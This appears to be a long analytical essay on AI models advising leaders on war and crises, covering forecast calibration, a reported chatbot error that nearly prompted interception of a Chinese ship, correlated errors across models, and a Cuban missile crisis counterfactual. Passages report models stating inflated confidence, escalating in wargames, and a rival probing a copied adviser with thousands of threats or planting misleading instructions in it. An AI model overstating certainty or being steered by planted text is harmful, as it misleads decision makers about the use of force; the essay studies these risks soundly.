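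Deciding how much the possible gains and losses matter is a political judgement about lives, alliances and the country's reputation. An AI adviser that reports a 70 per cent chance leaves that judgement to the leader. If it recommends a strike instead, its recommendation depends on some weighting of gains and losses that the leader may not know.

### Do numbers help or mislead?

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave national security professionals hypothetical high-stakes decisions, with the odds in words for some and in numbers for others. Those who read numbers were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather information first. The experiment tested a long-standing worry among officials that numbers would make guesses look scientific and embolden leaders.

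When the professionals had to make the estimates themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. So numbers seem to help the person who reads an estimate more than the person who writes it, though training might correct the writer's overconfidence. These were survey answers about imaginary operations, and a serving president under pressure might react differently. A number can also anchor the judgment of the people who hear it.

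Putting a probability into words makes it less accurate as well as less clear. In 2018 Friedman and four colleagues took more than 880,000 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and rounded them to the few levels of probability that official vocabularies allow. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. If AI models become very good forecasters, making them write "likely" instead of a percentage will make their forecasts less accurate.

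### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as their forecasts imply, so that about 70 per cent of the events they give a 70 per cent chance occur. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

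Suppose ten of twenty border crises lead to fighting. An adviser who says 50 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated and useless, with a score of 0.25. A better adviser says 80 per cent for ten of the crises, eight of which lead to fighting, and 20 per cent for the rest, two of which do. This adviser is also calibrated, and scores

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

An overconfident adviser who sorts the crises in the same way but says 100 or 0 per cent scores 0.20, which is still better than saying 50 per cent every time. But a leader who believed the 100 per cent forecasts would act in two crises where the danger never materialised, perhaps without having considered that it might not.

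### How well AI models forecast

ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with people on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Its human benchmark is a group of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In the first round, in 2024, the superforecasters scored 0.096 (lower is better), while the best model scored 0.122, about the same as the general public. By October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had passed the public. It scored 0.101 after adjusting for question difficulty, and the superforecasters scored 0.081.

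The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4.5, so the gap may well have closed. But the questions cover share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia pages as well as politics and conflict. A model could match superforecasters overall while still doing worse on the few questions that resemble those in a decision about war.

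Models' statements of their own confidence have a worse record. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence in its answers to exam questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training, but much less closely afterwards. In 2024 Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models asked to state their confidence mostly gave figures between 80 and 100 per cent, and were usually overconfident. Both results come from older models, so they are a reason to test current models for the same problem, but weaker evidence of how those models behave.

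Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offered an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the formula for acting, this sets C to zero, so the threshold is zero and any guess with a chance of being right raises the model's expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75 per cent sure, and deducting three points for an error, which is again the case of B = 1 and C = 3. Such a test would reward a model for declining to answer at the same level of confidence at which a cautious president would decline to act.

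Asking a model the same question twenty times and getting "probably" each time does not make the chance 100 per cent.

### Why rare wars make this hard to check

Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and wars between states are rare. Suppose a model gives a 5 per cent chance of war in each of twenty separate crises, and one war follows. The outcome matches the forecasts exactly, but if the true chance were 10 per cent each time, there would still be a 39 per cent chance of seeing one war or none. A government could take decades to collect forecasts for twenty comparable crises, and it would replace the model many times before then.

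Small probabilities of terrible events can decide a policy. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "remote" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. A president might accept a one-in-a-million risk of nuclear war but refuse a one-in-a-hundred risk.

Advice can also change the outcomes used to judge it. If a model predicts that a strike would start a wider war and the president calls off the strike, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Claude's memo for Alex de Waal put the chance of a prolonged regional war with Iran at 40 to 50 per cent, and no single outcome could have shown that figure to be wrong. Past wars would supply more test cases, but models' training data includes accounts of how those wars ended.

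Governments can test a model on events that happen more often than war, such as missile tests, border clashes and mobilisations. A model that is badly calibrated on these should not give a cabinet probabilities of war. A good record would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a crisis that leads to war may differ from the hundreds that don't.

### The Chinese ship

The false report about a Chinese ship's nuclear cargo, which Raskin and Garcia raised in their letter to Trump, circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026) that the military had made plans to intercept the ship. They cited four unnamed sources. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

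Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence and linked the material to nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the format of a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like conventional analysis.

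CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) also reports that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The claim that the episode nearly started a war is one source's opinion, since China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. It is also unclear how senior the officials who approved the preparations were, or whether Trump knew about them. The episode therefore shows that AI output affected preparations to use force, but not that a president acted on it.

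The uncertainty could have disappeared at several points. A manifest and some intercepts rarely prove what a cargo is for, so the chatbot's conclusion was an inference from incomplete evidence. It is unclear whether the chatbot's answer included any caveats. The rewrite may have removed them, or there may have been none, in which case the analyst needed to add some. A second pass through an AI could not supply a probability that nobody had worked out. A model asked for a standard report can also produce stock phrases about confidence, because such reports normally contain them.

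The rewrite also hid where the claim came from. Readers of a normal report assume that an analyst has weighed the sources, so they would have had little reason to ask whether a person had checked the cargo. The report most needed a warning about its responsiveness, because the claim collapsed as soon as officials examined the evidence behind it. Even a commander who thought the claim 80 per cent likely should have waited for a check that was so quick and could change so much.

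The officials who stopped the operation did what human review is supposed to do, but very late. CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and that pressure to work quickly could lead analysts to accept AI conclusions without enough checking. According to Schuler, the agencies and the military have no single standard for verifying AI output.

### Briefing leaders on AI-derived intelligence

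Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had commissioned a study of this problem more than three years before the ship report became public. The Alan Turing Institute published the study as *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). The research took seven months and included interviews and focus groups across the intelligence agencies and government, as well as an exercise in which senior officials responded to AI-derived intelligence in a simulated scenario.

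The officials trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes, and they trusted it more when sources that did not involve AI supported its conclusions. Both attitudes are sensible in general, but officials who held them could still have missed the error about the ship. The chatbot had made an error of identification, where the officials trusted AI more. Its answer also drew on both public information and intercepts, which could easily have looked like independent support even though the chatbot alone had interpreted them.

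Hughes and colleagues argue that an agency that refuses to use AI could miss patterns in the data and so fail in its duty to cover the evidence fully. They say the body that produces an assessment should be responsible for checking the AI's error rates and limitations. They recommend standard terms for describing those limitations to decision makers, guidance on when an assessment must disclose that AI contributed to it, and formal accreditation for AI systems used in intelligence work.

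For leaders, they suggest a report that opens with a plain judgement and offers technical detail on request, so a prime minister wouldn't have to read pages of error rates. They also suggest short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. But a leader who doesn't know that AI was involved won't know to ask for the detail, and the leaders who most need the briefing may skip it. It would be safer to state the AI's role alongside the main judgement whenever that judgement depends on it, and to make the briefing compulsory when the decision is about using force.

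The study shows what officials said they would need to trust AI-derived intelligence. It did not test whether any way of presenting that intelligence leads to better decisions. Greater trust may not mean better decisions, since the people who read the ship report apparently trusted it.

The necessary information can fit in a few lines. The report on the ship might have read (figures invented): "A chatbot inferred from the manifest and intercepts that the cargo is nuclear-related. We put the chance at 40 per cent. No analyst has checked the manifest yet. Checking it would take two hours and could move the estimate below 5 per cent or above 90."

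## Similar models advising one cabinet or rival governments

A president who doubts one estimate can ask for others. In the crisis over the seized supply ship, five ministers might each report that the coastguard probably won't fire on a rescue force. Their agreement is reassuring if they reached it separately, but much less so if all five ministries asked the same AI model.

Correlated error is the tendency of two advisers to be wrong on the same questions. It differs from agreement on the truth. If two advisers are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, they will still agree 82 per cent of the time, nearly always because both are right. Correlated error also differs from coordination, where advisers agree because they have conferred or been told to. Two copies of a model on unconnected networks can make the same mistake without any contact.

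Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two advisers are wrong together:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the advisers' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Suppose each adviser is wrong on 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions. They are then both wrong 4 per cent of the time if r = 0, and almost 14 per cent if r = 0.6. A president who hears them agree should put the chance that they are wrong at about 6 per cent in the first case and 16 per cent in the second. One adviser alone would be wrong 20 per cent of the time, so the second adds very little when r = 0.6.

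### The effective number of advisers

Averaging several estimates cancels out some of their errors, but not the part that they share. If n estimates have errors of equal variance V, and every pair of errors has the correlation r, the average has an error variance of V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of V/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent advisers:

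m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.6, five advisers are worth about 1.5 independent ones (5/3.4). Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out. Even a hundred advisers would be worth less than 1.7.

| Correlation of errors | What five advisers are worth | Limit for any number of advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | None |
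| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The formula assumes that the advisers are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. Real advisers vary in both respects, so the result is a rough guide.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. (The 60 per cent is a rate of matching answers, so it cannot go into the formula as r = 0.6.) Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when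 they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but if the trend has continued, today's much stronger models make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes are more similar across models.

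Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, and applied the effective-number formula to the results. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine judges with unrelated errors would almost never be wrong when they agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli treated the answer given by most of 100 people as correct, and the questions that all nine models got wrong were mostly ones on which people also disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

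Forecasting is closer to what a cabinet needs. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions about world events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which made the three together worth about 1.2 independent models. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. Spiro contrasts this correlation with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Part of the models' correlation comes from the events themselves, since every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The true gap between models and people is probably smaller than the gap between these figures.

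Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models are wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that the pairwise correlations predicted. The 5.2 per cent is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A cabinet that consulted several models would be most exposed when all of them were wrong, because it would see no dissenting answer.

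A cabinet also wants ideas for its list of options, where there is no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models open-ended requests and found that different models gave very similar answers, with average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will look alike even if their ideas differ, and that nobody measured how similar people's answers would be. They still found some excess similarity when they used a stricter comparison. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80 per cent of the answers compared it to a river, though many other images appeared less often. Changing the prompt increased the variety, so staff who want unusual options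 should ask for them explicitly.

### American and Chinese models

American and Chinese models often make similar mistakes on general tasks. Chen's 67 models included the leading ones from both countries. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 made forecasts close to those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, while the forecasts of the American Grok 4 differed more.

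*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how models use software tools, counting only the steps a task left optional. An earlier Kimi model resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did. One possible cause is distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's output. A controlled test in the paper showed that distillation produces this kind of resemblance, but the test does not establish how Kimi came to resemble Claude.

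Chinese models differ more from others on politically sensitive subjects. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found framing in line with the Chinese state's position in 12.9 per cent of answers from Chinese models and 4.0 per cent from others, with the gap concentrated on sensitive topics. The rate for Chinese models was 18.7 per cent when the questions were in Chinese. *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025) also found that Chinese and Western models rated news coverage of each other's countries differently.

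In a crisis over Taiwan, an American and a Chinese model might describe the island's status differently and still make the same mistake about how quickly a blockade would cut off its fuel. A reader would easily notice the political difference but would be less likely to notice the shared error.

### Why sensible choices lead to shared errors

The theory behind this worry comes from Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, competing employers rank the same applicants. An algorithm that is more accurate than each employer's own judgement helps any single employer that adopts it, but if all of them adopt it, they can end up with worse hires overall. When they all use the same ranking, no employer can pick out a good applicant whom the others wrongly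 passed over.

A cabinet can make worse decisions even when each minister gets better advice. Suppose five ministers each rely on a human adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, and the advisers' errors are unrelated. A majority of the five will be right 94 per cent of the time. If all five switch to the same model, which is right 85 per cent of the time, they will all be wrong together, so the majority will be right only 85 per cent of the time.

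The example favors the human advisers, because human errors can be highly correlated too, as Western intelligence services' shared mistake about Iraq's weapons showed. If the five advisers had all relied on the same faulty source, switching to the model would have been an improvement. The hiring result also doesn't hold in every hiring market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a different one and concluded that monoculture posed no grave risk to overall welfare there.

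### One model behind several ministers

Briefs from the same model can differ if they draw on different evidence. The navy might give its copy plans for a rescue, while the foreign ministry gives its copy cables about earlier seizures. If both briefs conclude that the coastguard won't fire, their agreement has some value because it rests on two bodies of evidence. It has much less value if both ministries searched the same archive. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research, reports that giving AI forecasters separate evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence.

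The president can't tell from the briefs which of these cases applies. The cabinet secretary could find out by asking each minister which model the staff used and which documents the model read. The secretary could then tell the president that five briefs rest on, say, one model and two sets of files.

Staff could also use a check proposed by Gorbett and colleagues to test for shared errors before anyone knows the right answer. They would ask each model to judge two opposite claims separately, such as "the coastguard is more likely to fire than to hold fire" and the reverse. If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. In the researchers' tests, the check caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that two models had both accepted, after an adjustment for models' tendency to say yes. It can't catch a mistake that both models make consistently, and such mistakes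 are the most likely to persuade a cabinet because the answers are firm and coherent.

Using one model to play several advocates creates a similar problem. The model can argue for a raid as the defence minister and for talks as the foreign minister, but if it learned a false claim in training, such as that this coastguard has never fired on a naval vessel, both arguments may rely on it. According to the forecasting survey, discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. A cabinet can reasonably use the characters to collect arguments, but it should count them as one adviser.

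### Would shared models make rivals safer?

Similarity between rival governments' models might be an advantage. Wars can begin because one side misjudges what the other is about to do. If both governments consulted the same model, each could ask its own copy what advice the rival was probably getting. Models can already attempt such forecasts, as they did on every turn of Payne's nuclear games. The two copies might also interpret a troop movement the same way, so a step that one side meant as restraint would look like restraint to the other.

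A simple game shows when this works. Two countries, A and B, must each decide at the same time whether to wait or strike. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A strikes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries prefer peace, but if war is coming, each would rather strike than wait to be attacked. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to wait.

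Suppose the shared model advises both leaders that waiting is dangerous because there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will strike. For each leader, waiting is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and striking is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. Both strike and end up with 1 instead of 4, even if neither planned to attack before reading the advice, and each would afterwards think the model had been right.

Now suppose the AI adviser tells both leaders that waiting is safe because the chance that the other will strike is only 20 per cent. Waiting then has an expected value of 3.2 and striking 2.6, so both wait and the peace holds. The leaders could predict each other perfectly in both cases, but this made them safer only when each predicted that the other would wait.

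Sharing a model can still make it less likely that either rival attacks. Suppose a model raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of crises and leaders always follow its advice. If both sides use the same model and get the same answer, both strike in 20 per cent of crises. If they use two models whose errors are unrelated, both strike in only 4 per cent, but at least one side strikes in 36 per cent (1 − 0.8²), and a single false alarm is enough to start a war. Within a cabinet, correlated errors are harmful because someone needs to notice a mistake.

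That advantage disappears if leaders think about the advice the other side is getting. A leader who receives a warning from a shared model can infer that the rival has received it too and may be about to act on it, which is a good reason to strike. A false alarm is therefore much harder to dismiss than it would be with unrelated models, because then the leader could reason that the rival's adviser had probably recommended waiting.

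The game also assumes that a shared model gives both sides the same answer, but it may not. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Each government would also supply its own files and word the question its own way. The model might then warn A of an attack but reassure B, and A would strike while B waited.

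### When one side can question the other's adviser

Suppose A obtains a working copy of B's adviser, including its system prompt. If B built its adviser on an open model such as Llama, A can download the same model without spying, but would still lack B's secret files and any further training B had added.

A can now ask its copy of B's adviser how it would respond to a naval exercise, a blockade or a strike. If the copy recommends that B wait, A has good reason to wait too, because peace is worth 4 to A and a surprise attack only 3. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 5 to A, the same answer would give A a reason to strike. So whether access to the copy makes war less likely depends on what A wants, which B may not know.

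Access to a copy of a rival's adviser could also spread a false alarm. If A's copy of B's adviser recommends a strike and A treats that as B's decision, A has reason to attack first, even if B's leader would have rejected the recommendation.

Even if A wants peace, it could use the copy to bargain harder. It could test a thousand versions of a threat to find the strongest one that still leads B's adviser to recommend a concession. It could also look for news reports that would change the advice and arrange for B's system to find them. Once B suspected any of this, it might replace the model mid-crisis with one its staff had hardly tested. Or it might leave the copy in place and plant misleading instructions in it for A to find.

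### Choosing unlike models

One remedy is to use models that make different mistakes. Aitchison and colleagues tested this on 113 questions about world events, looking for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but dropping it reduced performance the most because its predictions differed from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The differences are small and reported without margins of error, but they suggest that a cabinet choosing a second model should consider how its predictions differ from the first model's, as well as its accuracy.

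Buying models from different companies does not ensure that they make different errors. Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, had the most similar errors of any pair in Kohli's panel. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another method it rose slightly. That share depended on how often each model was wrong as well as on how similar their errors were.

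A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent. For 98 per cent of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. Staff therefore gain more from investigating where a second model disagrees with the first than from counting it as another vote.

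A government could choose its models better by testing them on old intelligence questions with known answers and comparing their mistakes. It should also keep some analysts away from every model until they have written down their own view. Even these analysts would not be fully independent of the models, because models learn from what people write. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases on different topics already resembled the models' before ChatGPT was released, but this is weak evidence because the comparison covered only five topics.

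An American president might get the most unusual second opinion from a Chinese model. But on Taiwan, some of the difference would come from Beijing's official position, which helps in anticipating how China will describe events but is less useful for judging what is true. Officials would also have to run the model on their own computers, because typing the question into a service that China could monitor would be a security risk.

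Rival governments are unlikely to agree to choose different models. Each will want the most capable one it can get, and the findings of Kim, Goel and their colleagues suggest that highly capable models make similar mistakes. Different models can also respond to a crisis in the same way. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that every model it tested became more escalatory in a simulated dispute over Greenland, including Claude Opus 4.7, the least escalatory of them.

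### What secrecy changes

Governments keep their advisory systems secret, which removes most of the benefit of rivals sharing a model. A leader can't draw reassurance from a rival's adviser without knowing which model the rival uses, what instructions it has and which files it reads. If the leader asks their own model what advice the rival is getting, it may repeat its advice to the leader with the names changed. Intelligence analysts call this mistake mirror-imaging, and a fluent answer could make it harder to notice.

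Secrecy also weakens the argument that a shared false alarm would reinforce itself, because a leader who receives a warning can't be sure that the rival has received it too. But two governments can still misread the same missile test in the same way without knowing that they use similar models. Secrecy also prevents either government from confirming that it has chosen an adviser unlike its rival's.

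Governments are unlikely to offer full disclosure because it would help a rival manipulate the advice. They could disclose something narrower, such as a rule against striking in response to an AI warning of attack until people have confirmed it from a source the model did not use. The other side could not verify that promise in a crisis, but the promise would still give a leader who receives such a warning a reason to doubt that the rival is already acting on the same warning.

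## The Cuban missile crisis with an AI adviser added

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October and called in a group of advisers, which he formally named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, on 22 October. Historians know unusually well what the group said because Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note that nobody else in the room knew about the taping, except possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general. Readers can use the tapes to ask where a model's answer could have changed what somebody did.

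### From an air strike to a blockade

The first meeting turned quickly to bombing. Secretary of State Dean Rusk described two courses, a sudden strike and a public build-up of pressure that would give Moscow time to back down. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that any strike must come before the missiles were ready to fire and must also hit airfields. He said this might kill two or three thousand Cubans. By the end Kennedy had apparently decided on at least a strike against the missile sites. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, according to the transcript published by the JFK Library.

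That evening McNamara suggested a blockade as a middle course, though he thought it had major defects. He also complained that nobody had considered the consequences of an attack, and said he did not know "what kind of a world we live in" after one. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript by Naftali and Zelikow, also records General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saying the Chiefs would rather do nothing than bomb only the missiles. Kennedy replied, "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one."

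Kennedy kept to his public schedule so that reporters would not suspect a crisis. He campaigned in Connecticut on 17 October and left for the Midwest on the 19th, while his advisers met at the State Department. There they split into two groups, one drafting the case for a blockade and the other the case for an air strike, and criticised each other's papers. Later writers most admired this part of the process, but nobody taped these meetings, so historians rely on notes and memoirs.

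Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs before he left on the 19th. In a recording that History.com published as *LeMay and Kennedy Argue Over Cuban Missile Crisis*, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force called a blockade too weak and warned that refusing to invade would encourage the Soviets to move on Berlin.

Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October but did not drop the attack plans. The next day he questioned the general who would command the air strike. McNamara told him that troops could land within seven days of the first bombs, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Taylor said the military could destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles. On 22 October Kennedy announced the blockade on television, calling it a "quarantine".

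### Two letters and a secret assurance

On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent Kennedy a private letter. It vaguely offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba (Bundy and Blight, 1987, *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*). The next morning Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Later that day a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

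ExComm had agreed earlier in the week to bomb the missile site responsible if this happened, but President Kennedy held back. The Joint Chiefs proposed air strikes followed by an invasion. *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that Robert Kennedy teased Taylor with "Well, I'm surprised!" The president was more interested in a settlement. He thought most of the world would find a missile trade reasonable, but nearly all his advisers feared it would look like a betrayal of Turkey and damage NATO.

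President Kennedy settled the matter that evening with a smaller group in the Oval Office, outside ExComm. Robert Kennedy then told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within months if Moscow kept the assurance secret. The president's written reply promised only not to invade Cuba. Rusk also prepared a fallback in which the UN secretary-general would publicly propose the trade, but he did not reveal this plan until 1987. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles on 28 October, though he may have decided on it before Dobrynin's report reached him.

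### Was ExComm a model of good process?

Irving Janis used ExComm, Kennedy's group of advisers during the crisis, as his main contrast to groupthink, since many of the same people had approved the Bay of Pigs landing eighteen months earlier. This time Kennedy brought in outside experts, split the group into smaller ones and stayed away from some meetings so that members would speak more freely.

Much of what writers believed about ExComm came from Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*. Sheldon Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes, and he found the memoir badly misleading. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Stern describes Robert Kennedy, then attorney general, as a hawk from beginning to end who backed an invasion on the first day. The first evening's transcript supports this description. In it,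 Robert Kennedy wonders aloud about a pretext for war, such as whether to "sink the Maine again or something".

Stern also rejects the story that the Americans solved the crisis by answering Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second. He argues that it hid the missile trade and that the president accepted this trade against nearly unanimous advice.

If Stern is right, Janis's account explains the blockade better than the settlement. Writing out rival plans probably helped replace the air strike proposed on the first day with the less dangerous blockade. On 27 October, though, an open debate among experienced people led to strong advice against the compromise that Kennedy then made in private. Stern points out in another History News Network article that the Joint Chiefs had never supported the blockade either.

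### The first day, with an AI adviser

Suppose the White House had a present-day language model on a secure computer, trained only on material up to September 1962. On 16 October staff could have given it the analysts' description of the photographs, Khrushchev's public statements, the latest intelligence estimate and the military's plans for Cuba.

Very few people could have consulted the AI adviser. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, described a new security classification that restricted the intelligence, and Taylor expected to tell only about ten more people at the Pentagon that day. Bundy's staff might have asked how to get the missiles out of Cuba. An officer preparing Taylor's afternoon planning session would more likely have asked how many aircraft it would take to destroy them, and the model would have produced a plan of attack.

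An AI adviser could have corrected two simple errors that evening. Kennedy compared the Soviet move to the United States putting missiles in Turkey, which he said would be dangerous, and Bundy reminded him, "Well, we did, Mr. President." At that morning's meeting, Kennedy had asked about those missiles and been told there were about fifteen.

The other error came from General Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, who told the group that intelligence analysts had thought missiles in Cuba would not improve the Soviet position. As Naftali and Zelikow point out, the analysts had concluded that the missiles would bring a considerable military advantage but that Moscow would not take the risk. A model with the analysts' estimate in its context could have corrected Carter immediately. That would have helped Kennedy, who kept asking why Khrushchev had put the missiles there. The model could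 also have drafted the list of options and consequences that McNamara wanted overnight.

On the first day, the danger of an AI adviser would have been its speed. McNamara gave Saturday 20 October as the earliest date for a strike, because analysts had to interpret film from the next day's flights and planners had to turn it into instructions for pilots. Kennedy's advisers changed their minds in the days before Saturday, but software that did this work in minutes could have had a strike ready on Wednesday, when Kennedy still leaned towards one.

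Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have chosen to attack. Washington regarded the western hemisphere as off limits to hostile powers, and no sensor could prove that the missiles lacked nuclear warheads. The article concedes that a very good system might have favoured restraint. But its scenario gives the machine the power to decide. An AI adviser that recommended a strike on 16 October would have agreed with most of the people at the meeting, making their existing preference harder to abandon.

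### The choice of a blockade

By 19 October the model could also have had newer photographs, including some of sites for longer-range missiles, and the drafts from both groups. The people writing those drafts would have typed most of the questions. They could have asked the model to find weaknesses in the other group's draft, or in their own before the other group found them.

One useful contribution would have been arithmetic. Destroying 90 per cent of the known missiles sounds like success, but a single survivor could destroy a city. The Soviets had 24 launchers in Cuba. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being hit, and the chances were independent, the probability of destroying all of them would have been

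0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08

At least one launcher would therefore have survived about 92 times in 100. This figure assumes that the chances were independent, which is not quite true. Taylor had also warned on the first day that no strike would get everything. But a president told that the strike had an 8 per cent chance of destroying every launcher might react differently from one told "90 per cent", even though both figures describe the same strike.

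The strike group's model could also have made a bad forecast seem more authoritative. On 17 October an advisory council told the Joint Chiefs in a paper that Moscow would respond to an attack on Cuba with small-scale action at sea or in Iran, but would not seize Berlin. The council did not know what weapons the Soviet troops in Cuba had, but a model given its paper would probably have summarised the forecast faithfully.

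The model's bias might have mattered too. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," the Stanford political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider said of the models in her team's wargames, according to The Decoder. Those were older models, and the behaviour of later ones has varied widely with the prompt. A model as hawkish as LeMay would have supported the Chiefs' case while seeming to have no service's interests to promote. A very cautious model could have helped the blockade group in a similar way, by playing down the fact that a blockade could not remove missiles already in Cuba.

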